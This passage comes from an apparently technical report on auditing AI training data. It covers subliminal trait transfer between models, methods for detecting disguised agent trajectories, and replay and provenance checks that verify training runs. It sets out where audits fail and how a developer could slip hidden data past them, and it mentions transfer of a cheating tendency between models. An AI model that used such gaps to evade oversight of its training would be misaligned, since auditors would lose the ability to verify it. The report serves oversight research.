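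Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the two models having the same starting weights, the values that determine how a model responds. The instruction to love owls slightly changes the probabilities of all the teacher's outputs, including its numbers. A student that learns to imitate those numbers shifts in roughly the same direction as the teacher, including towards a preference for owls. The same numbers would have little of this effect on an unrelated model. They found no transfer between models with different bases, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

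Later work shows that a shared base model helps a lot but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of number-sequence experiments on small open models. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the preferred animal, and the median gain in probability among those students.

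| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, pre-training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

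Transfer between different Pythia models was often strongest after training long enough to also damage the student's general language ability. Transfer was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's full probability distribution over each next token than when they learned from finished text.

Tang and colleagues also found that the signal can be crude. They replaced the numbers in each list with random ones that matched only how often the teacher began a reply with each number. These artificial lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in three Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in four OLMo models. An auditor with access to the base model could compare its number frequencies with those in the dataset, but this comparison would miss signals that depend on the order of the numbers.

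### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Most experiments on subliminal learning use LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune a model. LoRA leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and r, the rank, limits how complicated it can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is a by-product of this method. In one of their experiments, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the figure was 1.0 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. When they trained all the model's weights directly, which is called full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared.

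The effect also depended heavily on context. The model had been trained with a standard opening instruction that identified it as Qwen. Without that instruction, the rank-32 model mentioned wolves in only 12.9 per cent of its answers.

The claim that LoRA is necessary now looks too strong, because Tang and colleagues produced the effect with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model. The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 examples per dataset. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a student's internal representation of unrelated pictures shifted towards the teacher's favourite thing. The average shift was 0.81 per cent with 10,000 number sequences and 5.44 per cent with 100,000. These students used LoRA, so the result doesn't show that more data would have the same effect under full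 fine-tuning, but a null result from 10,000 examples may be weak evidence about a large training run.

Nief and colleagues have better support for their claim that the effect is fragile. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also warns that changing any one of many experimental details can remove the effect, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits will transfer. These limits would make it hard for a developer to rely on the method to produce an agent.

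### Why a preference is not a skill

A preference for owls is simple to transmit. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that fine-tuning installs a single direction in the student's internal activity, closely aligned with the corresponding direction in the teacher. Shifting the activity along this direction makes the model more inclined towards owls whatever the question. An agent has to respond differently to each result, and a constant shift in one direction doesn't contain a rule for doing that, though it might make a model more inclined to use an ability it already has.

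The signal is also imprecise. In Amjith and colleagues' experiments, the original model named a cat as an animal it loved in 8 per cent of answers. Students of a cat-loving teacher did so in 42 per cent, and students of a cat-hating teacher in 39 per cent. The students had mostly learned that cats mattered, but not whether the teacher loved or hated them. Attitudes to the colour crimson carried over, so the result varies by trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own. If the signal often fails to distinguish love from hate, it seems unlikely to carry a long procedure accurately.

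In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence against this view by showing that some narrow abilities do pass from teacher to student. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network with 420 parameters. No model could have known this function in advance, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to everyday instructions, from which the researchers removed all digits and any words related to the task. After training on about 260,000 of these texts, a student's predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula.

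The student learned this only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. A student trained on the finished text learned to answer with four whole numbers, as the task required, but its numbers were no better than a constant guess. An auditor should therefore ask whether the developer also trained on another model's probabilities, which can carry much more information than text and wouldn't appear in a folder of documents.

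Dubiński and colleagues had more success with an ability that the student already had in a weak form, and the finished text was enough to transfer it. Before training, the student counted the letters in a list of words correctly 27.3 per cent of the time. After training on 11,000 ordinary answers from a teacher that was good at counting, students reached 44.1 per cent in one version of the experiment and 59.8 per cent in another. A control student trained on answers from the original model stayed at 26.6 per cent. When the researchers trained a model with a different base on a counting teacher's answers, that model didn't improve beyond its own control.

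This is more relevant to a tool-only rule than the owl experiments are, because ordinary models probably already have some agentic skill, as Zeng and colleagues argued. Answers written by a capable agent might strengthen that skill in a student with the same base, even if they had nothing to do with agent work. Nobody seems to have tested this. However, letter counting doesn't involve a long series of choices, and in all these experiments the student remained well below its teacher. Dubiński and colleagues also transferred conditional habits and a tendency to cheat at a game, but these changes in what a model chose to do don't show that it learned a new multi-step skill.

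### Finding a subliminal trait in the weights

An auditor may be able to find a subliminal trait in the model even when the text reveals nothing. Amjith and colleagues developed a *weight lens*, which compares the changes that training made to a model's weights with the directions that represent different words. For each candidate word w, it calculates

s(w) = Σ ‖ τ(w)ᵀ ΔWₘ ‖²

where τ(w) is the direction for the word, ΔWₘ is the change in one weight matrix, and the sum runs over the matrices. A high score means that training changed the model strongly in the direction of that word. Out of 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the hidden trait first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. Most of the misses were near ones, such as "kitten" for cat. The method needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, but not the training data.

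The lens worked on traits with obvious names, but the researchers didn't try it on skills. Agentic skill may not have a single direction that a word could pick out. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives a more pessimistic view of audits in general. It argues that their success depends on where in the network the signal travels, and reports a negative result for behaviour carried by the main body of the network.

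### A rule against unreadable data

An auditor's simplest response is to fail any dataset that contains unreadable or unexplained data. The developer then has to show what the data is, so the auditor doesn't have to break a code. This rule would cover compressed and enciphered trajectories, as well as the number lists used in most subliminal-learning experiments, since a developer would struggle to explain why a model needed 100,000 lists of random numbers.

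The burden would fall on developers with good reasons for using unreadable data. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* explores compression because it can make training more efficient and let a model take in longer documents. Models that process sound commonly train on recordings converted into numerical codes. Ordinary web pages and software also contain long unreadable strings, such as embedded images and security keys. Medical records and private messages are readable, but the developer may have no right to show them to an outsider.

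An auditor could reduce these burdens by accepting unreadable data if the developer supplied a program to decode it. The auditor would decode all of it and read a sample. This should work well for common file formats, but less well for text compressed with a language model. Arithmetic coding needs exactly the same probabilities for decoding as for encoding, and small numerical differences between two computers can make the output completely different. An honest developer's files might therefore fail to decode on the auditor's machine, so the rule should also require developers to keep the original text. For private data, the auditor could work on the developer's premises and take nothing away.

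Exempting small amounts of unreadable data would be risky. In a dataset of a billion documents, an exemption for 0.1 per cent would allow a million unreadable ones. Zeng and colleagues needed fewer than 2,000 trajectories to improve a model noticeably. The unreadable documents would still have to be in a form that the model could learn from, but the auditor couldn't check whether they were.

No readability rule would catch a well-hidden message. Such a rule would also miss the 11,000 ordinary answers that made Dubiński and colleagues' student models better at counting, because every answer was readable and had an obvious purpose. To catch them, an auditor would have needed to know which model wrote the answers and what that model had been trained to do.

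## Finding disguised trajectories by reading the data

An auditor who has the declared data can search it with format rules, n-gram overlap, embedding similarity or a language model acting as a judge, listed from least to most compute. No one has tested these methods directly on disguised trajectories, so the closest measurements come from research on benchmark contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's questions get into a model's training data and inflate its score. Researchers have measured how often developers' attempts to remove such questions fail when the questions have been reworded.

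The last column of the table is mostly inference from how each method works.

| Method | What it compares | What it outputs | Disguises that defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format rules | Each document with a list of patterns, such as role labels and tool-call syntax | A match or no match | Rewriting, encoding and often scattered steps |
| N-gram overlap | The wording of each document with that of known trajectories | Shared passages | Rewriting and encoding |
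| Embedding similarity | The general meaning of each document with that of known trajectories | A similarity score | Encoding, scattered steps and some rewriting |
| Language-model judge | Each document with a known trajectory or a written definition | A verdict with reasons | Encoding, scattered steps read one at a time, and rewriting if the original is missing |

Removing the environment's replies doesn't reliably defeat any of the four, because the agent's commands stay in the text.

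### Format rules

A format rule is a text search for strings that raw trajectories usually contain. It needs no specialised chips, can cover a whole dataset, and can find pieces of a split episode that keep their labels.

Rewriting removes those strings. The auditor could search for vaguer signs instead, such as phrases about running tests or opening files, but broad rules flag a lot of unrelated text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used keyword rules to try to remove nearly all discussion of AI from its training data, and they flagged 9.30 per cent of the pre-training data. The researchers deliberately accepted false alarms to miss very little, and thought the method probably unsuitable for production training runs.

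A broad rule can still work as a first pass. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, searched about 410 million documents for biological knowledge related to weapons. They had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from relevant papers. They then sent documents with at least two of these terms to a small classifier and cleared the rest, almost 92 per cent of the total. The whole process used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training their 6.9-billion-parameter model.

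On a set of test documents, the keyword stage caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents (its recall), but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were relevant (its precision). More than a third of the test documents were relevant. The share is far lower in ordinary web text, so precision would be lower there too. Keywords would probably also work less well for retold agent episodes, which use the everyday language of software and office work, than for virology, whose vocabulary rarely appears elsewhere.

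### N-gram overlap

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. OpenAI checked GPT-3's training data for 13-grams that also appeared in a benchmark, and GPT-4's for shared strings of 50 characters. An auditor who had the original trajectories could check for text they share with the training data in the same way. This would find undisguised pieces of a split episode, as well as long commands and written thoughts left after a developer had deleted the observations. It would miss the search command in the bug-fix episode, which has only seven words.

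Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who are not the group that built Terminal-Lego, showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that rewording defeats this method. They had a language model reword the questions in three benchmarks, then trained models on the new versions. The models are old now, but the effect was large.

| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after training on reworded questions |
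|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| HumanEval, short programming tasks | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |
| GSM-8K, school mathematics | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |

In their detection tests on MMLU and HumanEval, a search for shared 10-grams found none of the reworded questions.

The reworded questions kept what the models needed for the test, which was largely the answers to those same questions. A reworded trajectory doesn't give an agent the answer to its next task, so these gains are probably much larger than a developer could expect from disguised data.

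N-gram overlap also produces false alarms. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, it matched two different questions about group theory because both offered the same four combinations of true and false as answers. Standard error messages would cause similar false matches in a search for trajectories.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

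cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This equals 1 when the vectors u and v point in the same direction and is near 0 when they have little in common. A reworded text can therefore score highly even if it shares no phrases with the original.

Yang and colleagues tested several detectors on 100 pairs of original and reworded questions and 100 random pairs. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and equal 1 for a perfect detector.

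| Detector | MMLU, algebra | MMLU, sociology | MMLU, US history | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-QA embeddings | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.938 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 | not tested |
| Embeddings, then a language-model judge | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.995 |

Embeddings work well here but depend on a threshold, the similarity score above which a pair counts as a match. The researchers found that 0.8 might suit algebra but would miss many reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions. An auditor would probably need different thresholds for terminal sessions, web research and office work, and would need examples of each to set them.

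Embeddings also reflect a text's topic more than its format. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and news articles. When they grouped the pages by embedding, the groups matched the topics much better (0.46) than the formats (0.13), on a scale from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. A search for text similar to the bug-fix episode would therefore mainly return text about billing software, which might include manuals as well as retellings of the episode.

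### Judgement by a language model

A language model can judge whether two texts have the same content, but checking every training document against every known item would take far too many comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore built a two-stage detector. For each test question, it uses embeddings to find the most similar training items, then has GPT-4 check whether any of them is a reworded version. The detector scored at least 0.94 in every test, including those with questions translated into Chinese, where the Multi-QA embeddings alone scored between 0 and 0.179.

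These tests were easier than a real search because half of the pairs were true matches and half were random, whereas a real dataset contains very few matches and many near misses. But the detector also found reworded questions in datasets that developers were using. In CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, it found reworded versions of 12.8 per cent of HumanEval's tasks.

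An auditor without a list of known trajectories would have to judge each document by itself, which takes more compute. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, estimates that running a classifier with 8 billion parameters over one pre-training corpus would take more than 200,000 GPU-hours. The developers were looking for factual documents, and they ran filters that needed less compute before the classifier. This setup kept about 95 per cent of the relevant documents and used less than a tenth of the compute.

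The same developers also found that a small filter can miss the most important documents. Their half-billion-parameter classifier had about the same test score as the large one, but it rejected some documents that the large one ranked highly. Adding those documents to the training data produced the most consistent gains. An auditor who uses a small model as a first stage should therefore check which documents it misses, as well as how many.

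### Reworded duplicates in real training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for semantic duplicates of test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their datasets. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. For example, one question in MBPP, a benchmark of simple programming problems, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any run of numbers in a list. The two share little wording, but the same short algorithm solves both.

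The researchers embedded 1 per cent of the pre-training data and all the data from later training stages, then had a language model judge the closest matches. They found duplicates of every MBPP problem and of 75.9 per cent of the harder problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Only 28 per cent of the CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, and the rest of the duplicated problems were found by looking further down the list. Duplicates were almost absent below a similarity of 0.35 but made up 60 to 85 per cent of matches above 0.8, so even the closest matches had to be judged.

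Embedding this sample took eight H100 chips about two days. The full pre-training set would have taken the same chips more than six months, which a government could afford but a small audit firm might not be able to.

Spiesberger and colleagues also sorted the duplicates by type. The figures are percentages of the duplicates they classified.

| Relation to the test question | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
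| Almost word for word | 15.3 | 2.2 |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| Different programming language | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| Different human language | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Opposite version of the problem | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| More general problem | 8.0 | 22.6 |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2 | 42.9 |

Developers' usual checks miss most of these duplicates. When the researchers applied published methods to the confirmed duplicates, no single method removed more than 6.5 per cent. All the methods together removed 10.87 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57 per cent of the MBPP ones. The methods miss so many because they are lexical, meaning that they compare wording. In the researchers' survey of nine model releases, every method that a developer named was lexical. The report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentioned a semantic check but did not name the method. An auditor who used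 the industry's standard methods would therefore probably miss most reworded trajectories.

Duplicates also affected what models learned. The researchers took 10,000 fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with new versions of murder-mystery puzzles from the benchmark MuSR. Three models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on other MuSR puzzles than models trained without the duplicates. In a separate experiment, training on texts whose embeddings were merely close to those of MuSR puzzles made almost no difference. But reworded logic puzzles from another benchmark barely helped, and the most heavily altered versions lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Whether models still learn from a text after it is rewritten seems to depend a lot on the material.

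### Searching without the original

An auditor checking for benchmark contamination can search for the benchmark's questions, but one looking for disguised trajectories may not have the originals. Without them, the auditor can't check for n-gram overlap and can only use an embedding search to look for text similar to other trajectories. The auditor could collect public trajectories and run agents on public tasks to produce more. This might expose a developer who had disguised a public dataset, but probably not one who had used private episodes.

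Companies that sell trajectories could help by marking them. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method of inserting extra actions into trajectories so that a dataset's owner can trace its later use. The mark would have to survive the disguise, and this approach wouldn't help detect trajectories that a developer produced itself.

Other differences make the auditor's task harder. Spiesberger and colleagues think the contamination they found was probably accidental, whereas a developer hiding trajectories would be trying to avoid detection. It is also less clear what counts as a duplicate of a trajectory. Two programmers who each run the tests, find a function and correct a line have followed the same method. If a shared method were enough to make two trajectories duplicates, as a shared algorithm is for two problems, much of the writing about debugging would count.

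Without the originals, the auditor has to detect a type of document, and O'Brien and colleagues provide a useful precedent. Their expert-labelled examples were almost all scientific papers, and they worried that a classifier trained on these would miss the same knowledge elsewhere, so they had a language model rewrite each relevant paper as a lecture, an exam and an article, and added these versions to the training examples. They included papers on ordinary biology as counterexamples so that the classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising biology. They also kept all versions of a paper in the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the classifier could have done well on the test by recognising papers it had already seen.

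An auditor could rewrite public trajectories as narratives, conversations and questions, then train a classifier to distinguish them from genuine tutorials and debugging threads. The classifier might not recognise a kind of disguise that the auditor hadn't thought of.

The auditor should also score passages instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a 2026 paper on removing medical knowledge from training data, reports that only about 23 per cent of documents contained no medical tokens. A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents must therefore either discard many documents with a little medical content or let much of that content through. A short agent episode within a long document would cause the same problem.

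### Error rates in a large dataset

Suppose a dataset has 10 million documents, of which 10,000 are disguised trajectories, and a detector finds 90 per cent of the disguised documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It flags 9,000 disguised documents and 99,900 ordinary ones, so only about 8 per cent of its flags are correct.

In general, if a share π of the documents are disguised, the detector has recall r, and it wrongly flags a share f of the innocent documents, its precision is

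rπ / ( rπ + f(1 − π) )

When π is tiny, even a small f produces more false flags than true ones. If the dataset contained only 1,866 disguised trajectories, the number Zeng and colleagues used, precision would fall below 2 per cent.

Published scores can hide this problem. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise duplicates of MBPP problems, and it reached 97.7 per cent precision and 89.3 per cent recall on a test set in which a quarter of the items were duplicates. It wrongly flagged 3 of the 420 non-duplicates, about 0.7 per cent. At the same error rates, its precision would fall to about 11 per cent in a dataset where one document in a thousand was a duplicate.

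A second review stage has to remove most of the false flags without losing many of the true ones. Suppose it keeps 8,100 of the 9,000 disguised documents it receives, or 90 per cent. For 90 per cent of the final flags to be correct, it can let through only 900 of the 99,900 innocent documents, an error rate of 0.9 per cent. The judge that Spiesberger and colleagues used mislabelled up to 5.5 per cent of non-duplicates as duplicates. At that rate, about 5,500 innocent documents would remain, and only about 60 per cent of the final flags would be correct. The two stages together would miss 1,900 of the 10,000 disguised documents.

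The second stage receives only documents that already look suspicious, so its error rate will probably be higher than on random text. It therefore needs evidence that the first stage didn't use, such as details that nothing earlier in the document explains, or links to other fragments of the same episode.

An auditor who only wants to know whether the developer broke the rule doesn't have to classify every document correctly. If 8 per cent of the first detector's flags are correct, a random sample of 50 flagged documents has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one disguised trajectory. A small team could read that many in a day or two. But this works only if a careful reader can recognise a disguised trajectory.

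Counting flags would not be enough to detect the disguised documents. They raise the total from about 100,000 to 108,900, but a dataset without them would produce about the same total if the detector's false-positive rate were 1.09 per cent instead of 1 per cent. A slightly larger share of software tutorials could easily cause that difference.

### Tutorials, debugging threads and incident reports

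Many people write about work that takes several steps. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract step-by-step procedures from 980,000 web pages that a classifier had labelled as tutorials. This produced 351,162 procedures of 5 to 15 steps each, from about 189,000 websites. The paper excluded any procedure that required clicking through a software interface, so the count leaves out many of the tutorials that most resemble an agent's work. The extraction cost $5,717, which suggests that an auditor could cheaply assemble a large set of genuine procedures to test a detector on.

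Tutorials usually describe only the successful route. Debugging threads and incident reports are harder to tell from disguised trajectories because they also include failed attempts, evidence and changes of plan. An engineer at a real company might find and fix the same billing fault, and describe the work in exactly the same words as a retelling of the bug-fix episode. No method that reads only the text could tell the two documents apart.

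Even a close match with a known trajectory doesn't show which text came first. *TongUI* (2025) describes a system that turns tutorials from sites such as YouTube and WikiHow into trajectories for agents that operate graphical interfaces, and GEM does something similar with ordinary web passages. If an auditor found a WikiHow article in the declared data that matched one of these trajectories step for step, the trajectory would most likely have come from the article.

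Signs that a language model wrote a document wouldn't prove that it is a disguised trajectory either, because honest developers also train on large amounts of model-written text. But an auditor who flags a document has a reason to ask the developer where it came from.

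## Checking where data came from and how the model was trained

A developer may train on data it didn't declare or lie about where a document came from, and even a careful reading of the declared data may not reveal either. Researchers have built several systems for checking whether a dataset produced a given model. Methods for checking a document's origin are less developed, and no published work appears to have tried either approach on disguised trajectories.

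### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a protocol that lets a developer convince an auditor that a particular dataset produced a particular model. It builds on Shavit's earlier proposal to check whether large training runs follow rules by monitoring the computation they use. The developer gives the auditor a training transcript containing the data, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training.

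Before training starts, the developer commits to the data by computing a hash of every document. A hash is a short string that changes unpredictably if even one character of the document changes. The developer then combines the hashes into a random seed:

s = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r )

Here H is the hash function, the d's are the documents, and r is a random number the developer picks so that it can run more than one experiment on the same data. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training documents. A developer who later wanted to present a false dataset would need one whose seed happened to lead to the same final weights. Choi and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that finding one would take an impractical number of guesses.

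The auditor then tests the checkpoints against the declared data, using the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the measure is

M(d, W) = (average loss on documents held out of training) − (loss on d)

M rises sharply at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then gradually falls. The auditor can detect this pattern by testing only 1 per cent of the documents. If the developer invented a checkpoint or skipped many of the declared documents, the rise will be missing or too small.

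The last step is replay. The auditor starts from checkpoint W(i−1), trains on the data declared for the next segment, and compares the resulting weights Ŵ(i) with the developer's checkpoint W(i):

error = ‖Ŵ(i) − W(i)‖ / average of ‖Ŵ(i) − W(i−1)‖ and ‖W(i) − W(i−1)‖

The auditor has to allow for a small difference between the two, because hardware adds some noise to every training run. Replay takes a lot of compute, so the auditor replays only the segments where something looks odd, such as an unusually large change in the weights, plus a few chosen at random.

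### How well replay finds undeclared data

Choi and colleagues tested the protocol mainly on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved every 1,000 steps. The memory test could distinguish honest training from runs that had skipped as little as 5 per cent of a segment's data. It couldn't detect undeclared additions, because an auditor doesn't know which extra documents to test. Replay detected them, even when the researchers had added only 5 per cent computer code to one segment of web text. Disguised trajectories that a developer left out of the declared data would be an addition of this kind.

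The seed check and memory test take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training. If training is divided into 18 segments, replaying each one adds about 5.6 per cent. Choi and colleagues warn that their protocol would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments. This is a serious weakness for a tool-only rule, because Zeng and colleagues improved a model's performance as an agent with fewer than 2,000 trajectories.

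The chance of finding a short stretch of undeclared training depends on how much the auditor replays. If k of N training steps used undeclared data and the auditor replays s steps at random, the chance of choosing at least one of the k is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, applied this to a fine-tuning run of 200 steps with 10 replayed. The chance is 5 per cent for one undeclared step, 23 per cent for five and 41 per cent for ten, and their simulations gave similar figures. They also tried to improve the odds by replaying steps with unusual losses or weight changes. This worked for steps with an altered learning rate but often did worse than random choice for steps the developer had skipped.

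Later systems keep a much finer record. The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) stores a compact fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at every update, and replays about 1 per cent of updates during training. At that rate, 100 undeclared updates have a 63 per cent chance of detection and 300 have a 95 per cent chance. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long with the system. The practical version runs a checking program on the developer's own machines, and depends on the developer being unable to tamper with it. Liu and Sharma also report that the 2023 memory test can't reliably detect added data, as its designers also found.

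Hardware noise is a separate problem, because an auditor who has to tolerate small errors may also tolerate a small amount of undeclared data. Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of these operations while training a 1.6-billion-parameter model. Anyone can now repeat any step of that run on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same weights. One person couldn't replay the whole run, so the developers, at the company Gensyn, propose that many volunteers each check a few steps.

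Fixing the order of operations slows training. Xia and colleagues measured a total slowdown of 13 to 50 per cent on a model with 7 billion parameters, nearly all of it from this change. *OVIG* (2026) argues that exact replay is hard to use in speed-optimised training, and proposes comparing gradients instead, allowing for ordinary numerical differences.

### Disguised data that the developer declares

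None of these systems detects disguised data that the developer declares. If the developer rewrites the bug-fix episode as a story, declares the story and trains on it, the hashes will be correct, the memory test will show the expected jump, and replay will reproduce the weights. The protocol shows that the model trained on the story, but not that the story came from a terminal session.

Xia and colleagues simulated a comparable case, in which the developer committed to harmful data and then trained on it as declared. The detection rate was zero no matter how many steps the auditor replayed. The simulation guarantees this result because nothing in such a run counts as a violation, and the researchers say harmful declared data is outside their system's scope.

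The table shows what an auditor should expect after replaying the affected part of a training run closely enough to detect the difference. The entries on loss masks and probabilities are inferred from the fact that both affect the loss and therefore the weights.

| What the developer does | Result of replay |
|---|---|
| Leaves disguised documents out of the declared data | Weights don't match |
| Declares harmless documents in their place | Weights don't match, and the memory test fails on the harmless documents |
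| Gives the auditor a false loss mask | Weights don't match |
| Trains on another model's probabilities but declares only the text | Weights don't match |
| Declares disguised documents and lies about their origin | Weights match |

Replay still helps with the last case, because the developer has to hand over the disguised text, which the auditor can then search. Liu and Sharma's certificates can also show whether a particular text was in the training data. But the check compares hashes, so a search for the original episode wouldn't find the story that disguises it.

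Cryptographic proofs have the same limit. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to prove, without revealing the training examples, that they all complied with a stated policy. Training on an example outside the permitted set makes the proof fail. But someone must first decide which examples to permit, and a reviewer who mistook the story for ordinary fiction would permit it.

### Earlier training and reinforcement learning

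The seed in Choi and colleagues' protocol fixes the initial weights, but mid-training and fine-tuning start from an existing model. An auditor would therefore need a transcript of every earlier stage. Many developers build on models that another company released without the training data, as most of the Qwen experiments described earlier did. Xia and colleagues have the developer commit to the existing model's weights, so the developer can't swap in a different model later. That commitment doesn't show what the existing model was trained on, so any agentic skill it already had would remain unexplained.

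Choi and colleagues also say that their protocol doesn't apply to online or reinforcement learning, because the developer can't compute the seed from data that doesn't exist yet. This excludes one of the main ways to train an agent. They do suggest a variant for data that arrives in large batches, with a new seed for each batch. Liu and Sharma's method of recording every update might also help, since it doesn't require the whole dataset in advance, but they tested it mainly on pre-training.

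### A record of each document's origin

An auditor needs provenance records to catch a false account of where declared data came from. For the story about the billing program, a useful record might contain the following.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Document | The hash of the finished story |
| Inputs | The hash of each text used to make it, with a link to that text's own record |
| Generator | The model that wrote the story and the hash of its weights |
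| Instructions | The full prompt, the sampling settings and the random seed |
| Later changes | Any editing or filtering |
| Job | When and on which machines the generator ran |

An accurate record would trace the story to the terminal session. The auditor wouldn't have to judge whether the story read like a disguised trajectory, so a better disguise wouldn't help the developer, who would have to falsify the record to hide the story's origin.

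The links matter because a developer could rewrite a text several times. Each version needs its own record, and the records need to lead back to a source that the developer's models did not produce, such as a web page, a licensed book or an employee's own writing. Some developers already keep such records for their own purposes, as Peng and colleagues did with their compiled examples.

Old datasets are harder to check because a developer may have bought the text from a supplier that kept no records, or collected it years before any rule required them. A regulator could accept a web address and a collection date for ordinary pages and require full records only for text that a model wrote or altered. This would save work, but it would give developers a reason to label model-written text as ordinary web text.

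How an auditor could expose a false record depends on the claimed source. For a web page, the auditor can compare the document with an independent archive's copy from around the stated date. Archives are incomplete, so a missing page doesn't prove that the record is false, but thousands of pages missing from otherwise well-archived sites would need explaining. For licensed text, the publisher can confirm what it supplied.

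Text supposedly written by employees is harder to check because the auditor can't reproduce it by rerunning a model. The auditor can instead interview the writers and estimate how long the work should have taken. At half an hour each, 1,866 debugging stories would take 933 hours, or about half a working year for one person, so a small team could have written them. At the same rate, 300,000 stories, the size of the SWE-ZERO collection, would take 150,000 hours, or more than 80 person-years. A developer that claimed its staff had written that many should have payroll records showing that much work.

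### Rerunning the declared generator

A developer might claim that a model wrote the billing story from the instruction "Write a story about a programmer who fixes a fault", with no other input. The auditor can give the same model the same instruction, settings and random seed, and check whether it produces the same story. If the developer had shown the model the terminal session, that instruction alone would almost certainly produce a different story.

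Hardware noise also complicates this test, because a tiny numerical difference can change one word and so everything after it. The auditor can avoid this by giving the model the declared story up to each position and checking only the next token. Many mismatches would then suggest a false record, since an honest one should produce only a few isolated ones. A developer might also try many seeds until one happens to fit, at least for short texts. A regulator could prevent this by borrowing Choi and colleagues' method and requiring developers to compute the seed from the hash of the prompt and the document's number.

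If an outside company ran the generator, the auditor may not be able to get the generator's weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a given output from a given input. Some of these proofs cover a whole generated text. The company could attach such a proof to each text, although producing one takes a lot of computation.

A random sample of reruns would find widespread lying but could miss a small set of disguised documents. If one record in a thousand is false, the auditor needs about 3,000 reruns for a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one false record. If only 1,866 documents in a billion have false records, the auditor needs about 1.6 million reruns for the same chance.

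It would be better to rerun documents that a text detector has flagged, such as the sample of 50 in the earlier example. Checking their records could expose a false origin even if a careful reader saw nothing wrong with the text.

### Accounting for computation

Producing disguised data also uses computing power, which the developer has to explain or hide. Compute accounting compares the total work that a developer's chips have done with the work it has declared:

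unexplained computation = total − declared training − declared use of models − other declared work

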